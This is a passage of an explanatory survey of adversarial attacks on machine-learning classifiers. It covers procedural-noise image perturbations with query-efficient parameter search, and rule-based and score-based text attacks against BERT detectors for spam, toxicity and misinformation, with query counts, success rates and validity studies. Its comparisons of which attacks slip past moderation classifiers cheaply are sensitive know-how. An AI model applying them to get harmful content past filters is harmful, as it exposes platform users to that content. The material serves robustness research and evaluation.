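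The most effective frequency is harder to predict. The networks without adversarial training were more vulnerable to Perlin patterns with finer bands and Gabor patterns with wider stripes. The adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to coarse patterns of both kinds. Co and colleagues suspect this is because the gradient attacks used in its training produced mostly fine patterns.

Another possible explanation is that these networks rely too heavily on texture to recognize objects, and noise changes the texture. Co and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the same noise also disrupts YOLO v3, which has to locate objects as well as name them. Three quarters of their Perlin patterns at least halved its mean average precision, a score that combines both tasks. The model often stopped detecting people. But a detector could also rely on texture, so this result doesn't rule out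 the explanation.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, found a similar drop on the newer YOLOv5. One Perlin pattern lowered its score on 999 vehicle images from 0.289 to 0.164, and a small network trained to clean up the images raised it only to 0.170. Their noise had a strength of 30, almost twice Co and colleagues' limit. They didn't test random signs at that strength, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the pattern and how much from strong noise in general.

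### Searching for good parameters

Four parameters are few enough to search efficiently with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings in few trials, which Co and colleagues used. After each query, the method updates a statistical model that predicts the probability the network would give the correct label at any other setting, and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement. Because the search uses the network's output probabilities, it is a score-based attack.

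They compared it with random parameters and with the bandit attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, which estimates the gradient from the model's scores and can change every number in the image separately. All the results are for Inception v3 with ε = 16 and exclude images that the network misclassified before any noise was added.

| Attack | Query limit per image | Average queries per success | Success rate |
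|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimization | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Bandit attack | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandit attack | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit attack | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

The averages cover only successful attacks. If each failed attack used all 100 queries, the first Bayesian search averaged about 15 queries per image rather than 7.

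The same method can search for one pattern to use on all images, with access only to the model's labels. Co and colleagues used it to choose a Perlin pattern on 50 images, then added that pattern to 5,000 others. The error rate was 71.4%, and only about 2% of random Perlin patterns produced a higher one. The search settled within 100 patterns, or at most 5,000 queries, and the attacker could then reuse the chosen pattern without further queries.

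### What the patterns cannot do

Raising the query limit from 100 to 1,000 added only 1.2 percentage points to the Perlin search's success rate, while the bandit attack kept improving and eventually overtook it. Co and colleagues attribute the small gain to the limited range of patterns that the Perlin formula can generate. If none of those patterns fools the classifier on a given image, more queries won't help. Adding parameters would widen the range, but a randomly chosen pattern might then be less effective.

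Procedural noise is also a poor way to make a model give one particular wrong answer. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, even the most frequent wrong label appeared on no more than 10% of the images. Some patterns that looked like a real object were exceptions. One striped Gabor pattern caused 61.8% error on Inception v3, which labeled 37.8% of the misclassified images "window screen". Perlin noise often produced the labels "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain". An attacker may be able to target such labels, but can't target every label.

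In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used gradients to set the parameters of Gabor noise and of simulated fog and snow, aiming to make classifiers output a chosen wrong label. The optimized versions caused confident errors, while random versions had little effect. This seems to conflict with the high error rates Co and colleagues got from random Gabor noise, but part of the difference may be that Co and colleagues accepted any wrong label. Kang and colleagues' snow also became lighter as it became more effective, so the gradients did more than increase its strength.

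### Simplex and Worley noise

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, tried two other textures from computer graphics. Simplex noise is a variant of Perlin noise that uses a lattice of triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, instead of squares. It takes less computation and has no preferred direction. Worley noise scatters points over the image and shades each pixel by its distance from the nearest point, making a pattern like biological cells.

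The ImageNet tests used all 50,000 validation images and a perturbation budget of about 12 out of 255. Inception v3's error rate was 63.4% with 100-point Worley noise and 50.7% with the best version of simplex noise. Both figures include images that the network misclassifies without noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, simplex noise was stronger, with 37.4% error on VGG-19 compared with 31.4% for Worley noise.

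Yan and colleagues conclude that their textures outperform Perlin noise, but they tested Perlin noise with only one wavelength and one band frequency. In Co and colleagues' experiments, the choice of parameters alone moved the error on Inception v3 from 26.4% to 73.2%. A fair ranking would test each texture with many settings.

In their comparison with transfer attacks, PGD images computed on Inception v3 caused only 29.2% error on VGG-19, while Worley noise caused 62.1%. Co and colleagues measured 29.4% error on VGG-19 with no noise, so the transferred PGD perturbations may have added almost no error, though the two teams used different samples of images.

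### Vision transformers and vision-language models

Co and colleagues tested only convolutional classifiers. Many newer models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that transformers learn fewer low-level features than convolutional networks and resist high-frequency perturbations better. If procedural noise works by imitating low-level features, it should be less effective against transformers.

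The closest evidence comes from simpler kinds of noise. In *HOLE* (2025), Gaussian noise, which adds random amounts drawn from a bell curve to the pixel values, lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 89.5% to 63.0%. A vision transformer that started at 96.0% stayed above 89%. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turned a tenth of the pixels fully dark or bright, reduced ResNet-50 to 10.0%, no better than guessing among ten categories, and the transformer to 62.0%.

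*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) reports that transformers withstand local texture noise better than convolutional networks but are especially vulnerable to changes in phase, which shift the waves that make up an image without changing their strength. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that the vision transformers of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, coped badly with Gaussian noise, mainly because of the constants that rescale pixel values before they enter the network. Replacing these with the constants from other transformers made the models more robust.

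Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, often contain such transformers. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested three with 7 to 13 billion parameters and found that even slight Gaussian noise made their answers less helpful and less safe. The paper attributes this to a lack of noisy images in training, and further training on such images helped.

The type of noise can also matter for these models. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) added noise to the camera images of a model that controls a robot. The robot failed 48% of its tasks under Gaussian noise, 83% under speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas, and 85% under salt-and-pepper noise. But salt-and-pepper noise can move a pixel across its whole range, so part of the gap may be due to the size of the changes rather than their pattern.

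## How many model queries do rules save, and what success do they keep?

An attack on a classifier can require up to four kinds of computation: generating the altered input, running the target model on it (a forward pass), computing gradients (a backward pass), and running any helper model that proposes or checks changes. A rule-based attack usually requires only the first two, and generating the input takes almost no computation.

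The number of queries is a good measure of how much computation a rule takes, because running the model takes far more computation than editing the text. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has about 85 million weights in its layers. A forward pass uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 3.4 billion operations for a sentence of 20 tokens. Swapping two letters only requires copying a string of perhaps a hundred characters with two of them exchanged, which takes around a microsecond.

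Query count is a worse measure for gradient-based attacks. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one step of PGD takes about as much as three queries, and 40 steps take about as much as 120. But an attacker who can compute gradients usually has a copy of the model and can run it without being noticed or charged.

Helper models add computing time that query counts leave out. BERT-ATTACK keeps this time low by running its helper, an ordinary BERT model, once on the whole text to get candidates for every position, with extra runs only for words that the tokenizer splits. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) report that it took 16.0 seconds and 454 queries per film review. TextFooler took 42.4 seconds and 1,134 queries, and the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues took 2,582 seconds and 6,493 queries. These figures work out at 35, 37 and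 about 400 milliseconds per query, so TextFooler was slower than BERT-ATTACK almost entirely because it made more queries. The genetic algorithm also scores its candidates with a language model, which probably explains much of its longer time per query.

A provider can also block an attacker who sends too many queries in a short time, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *TextHacker*. Social media platforms don't disclose their limits, but *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) estimates them at 10 to 100 posts per user per day. An attack that needs 2,000 queries would take at least 20 days under such a limit.

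### ROCKET on ten security datasets

Chen and colleagues compared ROCKET, their procedure of adding a distractor and then trying random letter edits, with five published attacks. Four of these replace words:

- TextFooler, which *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced as a simple baseline, takes substitutes from a word's neighbours in an embedding space.
- PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet. It ranks words by their importance combined with how much their best substitute would help.
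- BERT-ATTACK takes substitutes from its helper model.
- SememePSO takes synonyms from HowNet, another dictionary, and improves a whole population of altered texts at once.

The fifth, DeepWordBug, edits letters. Every attack targeted BERT-base and had access only to its output labels. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries per text for ROCKET and two of the other attacks, with DeepWordBug at the stronger of two settings.

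| Dataset | Texts to detect | ROCKET | BERT-ATTACK | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUN | Unreliable news | 7.2%, 300 | 7.0%, 3,967 | 0.2%, 287 |
| SATNews | Satirical news | 4.4%, 324 | 30.6%, 5,102 | 1.9%, 431 |
| Amazon-LB | Unverified product reviews | 38.7%, 219 | 43.0%, 1,625 | 12.4%, 162 |
| CGFake | Computer-generated reviews | 97.2%, 37 | 94.6%, 401 | 68.8%, 75 |
| HSOL | Hateful or offensive tweets | 72.4%, 19 | 56.8%, 139 | 85.4%, 22 |
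| Jigsaw2018 | Toxic comments | 64.2%, 79 | 40.4%, 451 | 57.6%, 46 |
| SpamAssassin | Spam | 1.1%, 60 | 2.2%, 4,336 | 0.0%, 264 |
| Enron | Spam | 6.5%, 57 | 1.4%, 2,955 | 0.0%, 182 |
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 84.5%, 21 | 90.3%, 141 | 79.9%, 27 |
| FAS | Sensitive information | 82.0%, 53 | 92.4%, 306 | 77.6%, 40 |

ROCKET and BERT-ATTACK each had the higher success rate on five of the ten datasets, and their average success rates were 45.8% and 45.9%. ROCKET needed an average of 117 queries per text, while BERT-ATTACK needed 1,942. TextFooler never succeeded on more than 24% of texts.

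Nearly every attack failed on spam. ROCKET had the highest success rate on Enron, at 6.5%, and no attack exceeded 2.2% on SpamAssassin. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of confidence scores and to features of the tasks, on which the classifier was very accurate (over 99% for spam). Text length may also matter. Texts in the two news and two spam datasets average more than 300 words, while those in the other six average about 100 or fewer. ROCKET's limits on edits don't increase with text length, so it can change only a small share of the words in a long message.

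### What people made of the altered texts

Chen and colleagues also had three annotators score 100 altered texts per attack for each of two tasks. A score of 2 meant the harmful or deceptive meaning was intact, 1 meant it was ambiguous, and 0 meant it was gone.

| Attack | Toxic texts | Fake or unverified reviews |
|---|---|---|
| ROCKET | 1.98 | 1.78 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker setting | 1.45 | 2.00 |
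| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 1.03 | 2.00 |
| PWWS | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| TextFooler | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.35 | 0.45 |

BERT-ATTACK's success rates overstate how well it works, since most of its altered texts no longer carried the attacker's message. The same caution applies to DeepWordBug's 85.4% success rate on hateful tweets, which was higher than ROCKET's 72.4%. At the weaker setting, DeepWordBug preserved the meaning of toxic texts better but succeeded on only 56.4% of the tweets.

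### Queries per success

An attack can have a low average query count because it stops early. A fairer measure is the number of queries per successful adversarial text, which is the average query count divided by the success rate. This only works if the average includes failed attempts.

The average query counts for the five rival attacks include failed attempts, because OpenAttack, the toolkit that Chen and colleagues used to run them, averages queries over every attacked text. Their results are consistent with this, since PWWS averaged 929 queries on Enron with a success rate of 0.0%. ROCKET's average appears to include failures too. Its spam settings allow two rounds of 30 modifications, and it averaged 60.1 queries on SpamAssassin, where it almost always failed.

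| Dataset | ROCKET | BERT-ATTACK | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-LB | 219 / 0.387 = 565 | 1,625 / 0.430 = 3,780 | 6.7 |
| CGFake | 37 / 0.972 = 38 | 401 / 0.946 = 423 | 11 |

At 100 posts a day, one success on Amazon-LB would take about six days with ROCKET and 38 with BERT-ATTACK.

Even on SATNews, ROCKET needs fewer queries per success than BERT-ATTACK, about 7,400 compared with 16,700. That would help someone who has thousands of satirical articles and wants to get any of them past the classifier. Someone with one particular article has less than a 5% chance of success with ROCKET, compared with about 31% with BERT-ATTACK.

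These figures leave out ROCKET's preparation. Chen and colleagues chose the distractor words, the number of copies and the limits for each task partly by how well the attack performed. A real attacker would have to use queries on similar trials, or guess. These extra queries could be spread over many messages, but they would matter for someone with only a few to send.

### Rivals without their scores

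Four of the five rivals use the model's confidence scores to rank words by importance, and SememePSO also relies on scores. When the model returns only labels, removing a single word rarely changes the label, so most words look equally unimportant, but ranking them still takes queries. DeepWordBug used 287.04 queries per LUN article at both settings, even though the stronger setting makes more edits, so it probably used nearly all of them for ranking.

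The missing scores may also help explain why BERT-ATTACK's texts were rated so badly. Without scores, the attack can't measure which substitutions helped, and may replace many words before the label changes. In Li and colleagues' own test, which provided scores, the attack changed 4.4% of the words in film reviews. Human judges still labelled 85% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 91% of the originals.

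Withholding the scores is realistic, but attacks that need only labels already existed. Chen and colleagues list one, HLBB, in their survey of earlier work but leave it out of their comparison. Yu and colleagues tested three label-only attacks on BERT: HLBB, TextHoaxer and their own TextHacker. They used five datasets of news, reviews and questions. With up to 2,000 queries per text, the attacks succeeded on 52% to 87% of texts.

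TextHacker begins much like a rule, by replacing words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then puts original words back or tries other synonyms. If the correct label returns, the word it just changed was probably important to the attack, so labels become informative once the attacker has an altered text that fools the model. TextHacker uses most of its queries to make the change smaller, which ROCKET doesn't attempt, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, ROCKET's lead over attacks missing their main source of information doesn't show that it would beat attacks built to work without that information.

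### The same kinds of attack with scores

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, tested several of these attacks as their designers intended, against four classifiers on four misinformation tasks. The attacks had access to the classifiers' scores. The classifiers ranged from a small recurrent network to a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The table covers two of the tasks, one with whole news articles and one with single sentences. Queries per success are again calculated from averages that include failures.

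| Attack | Success, partisan news | Queries per success | Success, propaganda | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 1,200 | 26% | 110 |
| TextFooler | 77% | 1,000 | 72% | 86 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 1,000 | 72% | 110 |
| PWWS | 79% | 2,600 | 74% | 180 |

Letter edits no longer reduce the number of queries per success here. DeepWordBug makes fewer than half as many queries per text as BERT-ATTACK, but it also succeeds less than half as often, so the two need about the same number of queries per success. The results are similar for the other two tasks, fact checking and rumour detection, where DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK are within about 20% of one another in queries per success.

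These results don't test ROCKET directly, because it adds distractors and doesn't rank words. DeepWordBug ran with its default settings, and heavier edits might have done better. On EDENCE, the stronger setting raised DeepWordBug's success rate from 22.9% to 79.9% with almost no extra queries. Still, the results suggest that ROCKET saves queries over BERT-ATTACK in large part because the attacker can't see the model's scores, and that an attacker who can see them has less reason to use a rule.

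A low query count doesn't show that an attack is good, or even that it is rule-based. SCPN, a trained paraphraser that doesn't use the attacked model's scores, changed the label of 82% of the partisan news articles with 12 queries each. But its texts scored 0.09 for similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for DeepWordBug.

ROCKET's results also come from a single model, and the number of queries an attack needs can depend heavily on the model it targets. For partisan news, the attack that Przybyła and colleagues rated best against each model needed 648 queries per article on BERT and 1,561 on the largest Gemma. For fact checking, the figures were nearly equal, at 147 and 142. Larger models weren't always harder to attack. On fact checking, the best attack scored higher against the largest Gemma than against BERT.

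### How much does searching add?

Yoo and colleagues measured the effect of the search method by varying it while keeping the permitted changes the same. For a text of W words with T substitutes each, a search that ranks the words first takes a number of queries proportional to W × T. A greedy search that reconsiders every word after each edit takes a number that grows with W² × T, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of queries.

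Replacing words in random order with synonyms from WordNet fooled BERT on 53.9% of restaurant and business reviews, with 118 queries per successful attack. Ranking the words by importance first raised success to 55.3% and queries to 232. Particle swarm optimization, the population method behind SememePSO, reached 74.9% with the same synonyms but needed 28,971 queries. How much ranking helps depends on the available substitutes. With synonyms from HowNet, it raised success from 72.3% to 92.3%, while queries rose only from 279 to 344. Even the random-order attack isn't purely rule-based, because it still uses scores to pick the best substitute for each word.

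Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, simplified the choice of substitute as well. They had set out to adapt an optimization method that works well on images. Their version, DiscreteZOO, tries several neighbours of a word in an embedding space and uses the changes in score to estimate which direction makes an error more likely. It then moves in that direction and picks the nearest real word. They compared it with heuristics that go through the words in random order and replace each with its closest, its farthest or a random permitted neighbour.

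Berger and colleagues' description of the heuristics as working without querying the target applies only to choosing the substitute. The attack queries the model after each replacement and undoes the replacement if the score gets worse. A further version, repeated random sampling, goes over the text several times.

The next table gives the success rates and average number of queries for attacks on BERT, tested on short film reviews. Under the strict constraints, each substitute must have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the whole text must meet the same threshold when compared with the original text. The looser constraints lower both thresholds to 0.7. Both sets of constraints require substitutes to have the same part of speech as the words they replace.

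| Method | Strict | Looser | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest neighbour | 11.1%, 5 | 27.0%, 9 | 55.5%, 13 |
| Random neighbour | 11.5%, 5 | 33.6%, 9 | 68.3%, 12 |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3%, 5 | 36.1%, 8 | 78.3%, 11 |
| Repeated random sampling | 17.3%, 15 | 63.9%, 18 | 98.7%, 16 |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4%, 33 | 60.5%, 66 | 97.9%, 119 |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 21.8%, 175 | 90.2%, 933 | 100%, 2,504 |

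Under strict constraints, the farthest-neighbour rule achieved more than half of beam search's success rate with about 3% of the queries. Without constraints, it achieved 78% of beam search's success rate with less than 0.5% of the queries. The pattern was similar on SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The rule's success rate was 11.6% under strict constraints and 81.0% without any, while DiscreteZOO reached 21.2% and 98.1% with about ten times as many queries.

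Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. At a similarity of 0.9, words have an average of only 0.72 permitted neighbours, and those with at least one average 2.63, so a sophisticated search has little to choose from. Without constraints, almost any search succeeds because the models are easy to fool.

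Berger and colleagues' appendix results with looser constraints support this reading but also limit how far it favours simple heuristics. When the attacks have real choices to make, beam search fools the model on 90.2% of the film reviews and repeated random sampling on 63.9%, though beam search needs over 50 times as many queries. On SNLI the success rates are much closer, at 90.1% for beam search and 84.5% for random sampling.

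Random sampling without constraints nearly always succeeded, but it changed 37.5% of the words in a film review on average, compared with 8.9% for beam search. When more than a third of the words are replaced with no check on meaning, the review may no longer express the same opinion, and the model's new label may then be correct.

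## How many of the altered inputs are valid, and how should a test be scored?

An attack on a text classifier can appear to succeed because it has changed the correct answer. In an example from Chen and colleagues' tests for RobTest, a positive film review began "I love the way that it took chances". BERT-ATTACK changed four words, including "love", which became "hate", and the classifier switched its label to negative. The new label is right for the new text, but the attack success rate counts it as an error.

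Chen and colleagues judge validity only by the part of a text that determines its label, so a review can lose an irrelevant detail and remain valid. A review can also become invalid even if no word with the opposite meaning appears. For example, they reject a version with "grwat lezps of fith" and several other typos because too little of the original meaning survives.

### What people found when they checked

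For RobTest, three annotators saw the original text and label alongside the altered text, and voted on whether the altered text was valid. For each kind and size of change, they judged 50 altered texts that had fooled the model. On average, they accepted 25.5% of the texts with contextual substitutions (words proposed by a language model, as in BERT-ATTACK), 20.0% of those with synonyms and 31.5% of those with typos.

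These averages hide large differences. The table shows the share of texts that the annotators accepted at each size of change.

| Kind of change | Size measured in | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Characters | 96% | 94% | 26% | 6% | 2% |
| Typos, one per altered word | Words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| Look-alikes | Characters | 100% | 98% | 94% | 86% | 70% |
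| Sound-alikes | Characters | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Inflections | Words | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Synonyms | Words | 44% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Contextual substitutions | Words | 46% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 6% |

The averages for synonyms and contextual substitutions match the means of the four columns from 10% upwards, and the average for typos nearly does. Typos limited to 10% of characters cause almost no problems with validity, whereas most successful synonym attacks are invalid even when they change only 5% of the words. The two rows for typos are also consistent, because one wrong letter in 30% of the words is only about 6% of the characters if words have five letters, and readers cope well with that.

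Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, judged word substitutions more harshly. They ran four attacks on BERT: TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-ATTACK and BAE, which resembles BERT-ATTACK but requires the original and altered sentences to be more similar. Crowd workers then saw single substitutions in short extracts and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the meaning was preserved. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"), compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-ATTACK and 3% for BAE.

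Most attacks replace several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every substitution is. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

Σ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q is the share of acceptable substitutions. For TextFooler, an attack that replaces one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that replaces three has a 1.4% chance. Over all the attacks, they conclude that 96% to 99% of the successes are invalid.

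The formula treats substitutions as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is untrue. They argue that it therefore overestimates the share of valid attacks, since readers tend to object more when several words change at once. But it could also underestimate that share if acceptable substitutions cluster in texts whose words have good synonyms. If every substitution worked in 24% of the texts and none worked in the rest, 24% of the attacks would be valid however many words they replaced. The criterion is also strict, because a substitution that alters a minor detail counts against the attack even if the correct label stays the same.

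Judges' answers also depend on how researchers phrase the question. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that people may call two texts "similar" just because they differ by a few words. So they asked judges to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes preserved the meaning, and set 4 as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. In one description of a film, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

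A third method is to have people do the task on the altered inputs. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), two annotators answer each question from the altered passage, and a third settles disagreements. This tests whether people can still find the correct answer, but not whether the rest of the meaning is intact. That difference helps explain why Li and colleagues' judges gave the original label to 85% of BERT-ATTACK's film reviews, while Hauser and colleagues estimate that under 2% of its attacks preserve the meaning.

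Morris and colleagues also measured how much of TextFooler's success depended on loose constraints. They raised the required similarity of words and sentences to levels that matched human judgement and added a grammar checker. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Hauser and colleagues object that such strict limits also reject substitutions that their crowd workers accepted, so the success rate with all valid substitutions allowed probably lies between these two figures.

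*Adversarial GLUE*, a 2021 benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues built from 14 kinds of attack, reports that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people. This much-cited figure should be read with care because automatic filters removed 60–80% of the examples before any person saw them. The filters rejected examples that failed to fool other models or changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which passed if at least four chose the original label. Roughly a third to a half of these passed.

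Typos did comparatively well after filtering. On MNLI, a task of judging how two sentences relate, filtering cut the success rate of the typo attack TextBugger from 69% to 8.9%, and that of TextFooler from 62% to 1.6%. TextBugger had the highest filtered success rate on three of the five tasks. These results are consistent with the ratings of ROCKET, whose toxic texts scored 1.98 out of 2 for preserved meaning.

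More recent attacks still have the problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a competition entry that removed words or replaced them with a language model's proposals. The attack worked well against the classifiers, but human judges found that only 7% of sampled texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these texts targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

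Validity can be much higher if researchers check it while building the test. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025), a language model screened each replaced word in arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. People then judged 50 questions from each of three datasets and found that 98%, 94% and 88% kept their meaning. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) manually checked 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques, and dropped every technique that preserved the correct verdict in 80% of cases or fewer. The remaining 15 preserved it in 90% of cases, and fewer than 1.5% of the failures were reversals between true and false.

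### Why automatic filters reject good typos

Checking by hand is slow, so many toolkits use an automatic filter. Chen and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a version of the same film review in which "chances" becomes "chancs" and "take" becomes "takke". Any reader can understand it, and real users make such mistakes, but three common filters may reject it:

- **Grammar.** A checker counts the misspellings as new errors.
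- **Perplexity.** This measures how improbable a language model finds a text. A misspelled word is improbable even when its meaning is obvious.
- **Sentence similarity.** The filter compares vectors that a model computes for the two texts. That model has a tokenizer too, so a typo can move the vector a long way without changing the meaning.

A version that changed only "love" to "hate" might pass all three, because it would be fluent, correctly spelled and otherwise identical to the original. *From Insight to Exploit* warns that replacing an adjective with its opposite could get past BERTScore, a similarity measure based on BERT's vectors. A filter can therefore remove valid typos while keeping substitutions that change the meaning.

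Chen and colleagues tested this by sorting altered texts into five levels according to how valid each filter predicted they were. The annotators' ratings did not rise consistently with the predictions of any of the three filters. Ranking the texts by how much the attack had changed them worked better. Similarity scores still provide some information about word substitutions. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted a substitution more often when the two words, or the two sentences, had a higher similarity score. Applying the same threshold to typos and synonyms is a mistake.

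Using a large language model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts, used Llama-3.3-70B to compare the meaning of 313 pairs. The judge gave low scores to changes that deliberately disturb the surface of a text, such as character edits, though a person could often recover the meaning. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o correctly classified 91.5% of the original film reviews, but only 61% to 66% of those altered by each of five attacks. Some of that drop must come from reviews whose meaning had changed, but GPT-4o may also have misclassified some validly altered reviews, and the two effects can't be separated from these figures.

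### Weighting results by the size of the change

RobTest doesn't try to remove invalid texts one by one. It tests the model at several sizes of change and gives more weight to the smaller ones, which are more likely to be valid. Let θ₁ be the model's accuracy under the largest changes, θ₂ its accuracy under the next largest, and so on down to the smallest. The score starts at V₁ = θ₁, and each further step gives

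Vₜ = βVₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ.

Suppose that β is 0.5, the value Chen and colleagues use, and that a model scores 20 under large changes, 60 under medium ones and 90 under small ones:

1. V₁ = 20.
2. V₂ = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40.
3. V₃ = 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 90 = 65.

The plain average of the three results would be 56.7. The final score is higher because the result for small changes counts for half of it, and the other two count for a quarter each.

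A larger β gives more weight to large changes. With β = 0.8 the same model scores 40.4, and with β = 0.2 it scores 82.4. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses to emphasize large changes, but with this formula a smaller β gives those changes less weight and makes the model look better.

With β = 0.5 and the seven sizes in RobTest's tables, from 5% to 60%, the two smallest sizes account for three quarters of the final score. This weighting suits typos, since the annotators accepted at least 94% of them at both sizes, but it suits synonyms poorly because more than half of the successful examples are invalid even at 5%. For sound-alikes, it gives too little weight to large changes that readers understand well. As a possible improvement, Chen and colleagues suggest using the human ratings as weights.

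### Average case and worst case

At each size of change, RobTest can report average-case accuracy, worst-case accuracy or both. The average describes how a model performs when ordinary users make mistakes, and the worst case is closer to how it performs against an attacker who keeps trying. Carlini and colleagues say the reason for a test should determine its method, so a spam filter facing an outsider needs a different evaluation from the vision system of a self-driving car. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing tool from research on image classifiers and other models, takes the worst case across several kinds of change, whereas RobTest scores each kind separately.

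How far the two measures diverge depends partly on the number of versions tried. Suppose that each altered version of a text has a 3% chance of fooling the model, independently of the others. Average-case accuracy is then 97%. The chance that at least one of 100 versions fools the model is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95,

so worst-case accuracy is only about 5%. With ten versions, the chance of at least one error is 26%. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many versions the model had to withstand.

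Failures on different versions of the same text are probably not independent, because the versions share most of their words. The model may classify a review full of praise correctly despite almost any typo, but misclassify a review that depends on a single word whenever a typo hits that word. If the model fails on every version of 3% of the texts and on no version of the others, the average failure rate is still 3%, but worst-case accuracy stays at 97% however many versions the attacker tries.

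RobTest's results show this clustering. A RoBERTa model trained on film reviews had an average-case accuracy of 90.1% when 5% of the characters had typos. Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 versions of each review, and the model classified about a third of the reviews correctly in every version, for a worst-case accuracy of 35.5%. If failures were independent and equally likely for every review, worst-case accuracy would have been about 0.003%.

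Invalid texts also distort worst-case accuracy more than average-case accuracy. If one of 100 versions of a review reverses its meaning and the model correctly changes its label, average-case accuracy for that review falls by one percentage point. Its worst-case result, however, goes from right to wrong.

### Rules and scores in RobTest

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of RoBERTa on 1,000 texts each from collections of film reviews, news articles and online comments. They compared rule-based attacks with score-based ones that make the same kinds of change. The score-based attacks mask words to rank their importance, then concentrate changes on the most important ones. The next table gives the smaller model's accuracy on film reviews with typos. Without typos, the model classified 95.3% of the reviews correctly.

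| Characters changed | Average case, rules | Average case, scores | Worst case, rules | Worst case, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.1% | 71.7% | 35.5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 60.0% | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 0.4% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 48.9% | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| Weighted score | 82.7 | 63.8 | 21.4 | 49.8 |

The score-based attacks did more harm than the rules on average, but less in the worst case. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because scores confine the search to a few important words. A typical score-based version changes an important word, but the versions are so similar that if one fails, the others are likely to fail too. Random typos are usually harmless, but 100 attempts cover far more of the text. Invalid texts can hardly explain the gap at 5%, where the annotators accepted 96% of the successful typos. At 30% and above, most successes are invalid,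 so the comparison is of little use for judging robustness.

The pattern holds for most kinds of change, with a few exceptions. When attacks appended irrelevant text to film reviews, the score-based ones did more harm on both measures. At a change of 0.1 in sentence similarity, the smaller model's worst-case accuracy was 64.0% under rule-based attacks and 41.0% under score-based attacks. This fits the explanation, since an attack that adds text doesn't have to confine itself to a few of the original words. With synonyms, rule-based attacks did more harm even on average once they had changed 20% of the words in a film review.

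The numbers also contain an inconsistency. For news articles with typos in 10% of the characters, the smaller model's average-case accuracy under score-based attack was 65.2% and its worst-case accuracy was 71.1%. The worst case can't be better than the average if both come from the same set of altered texts, so the two measures must come from different sets, at least here. The gaps for film reviews are large enough that the general pattern probably holds, but small differences in these tables aren't reliable. An attacker who knows the scores can still make random typos, and could combine the two methods, so the pattern doesn't mean that knowing the scores is a disadvantage.

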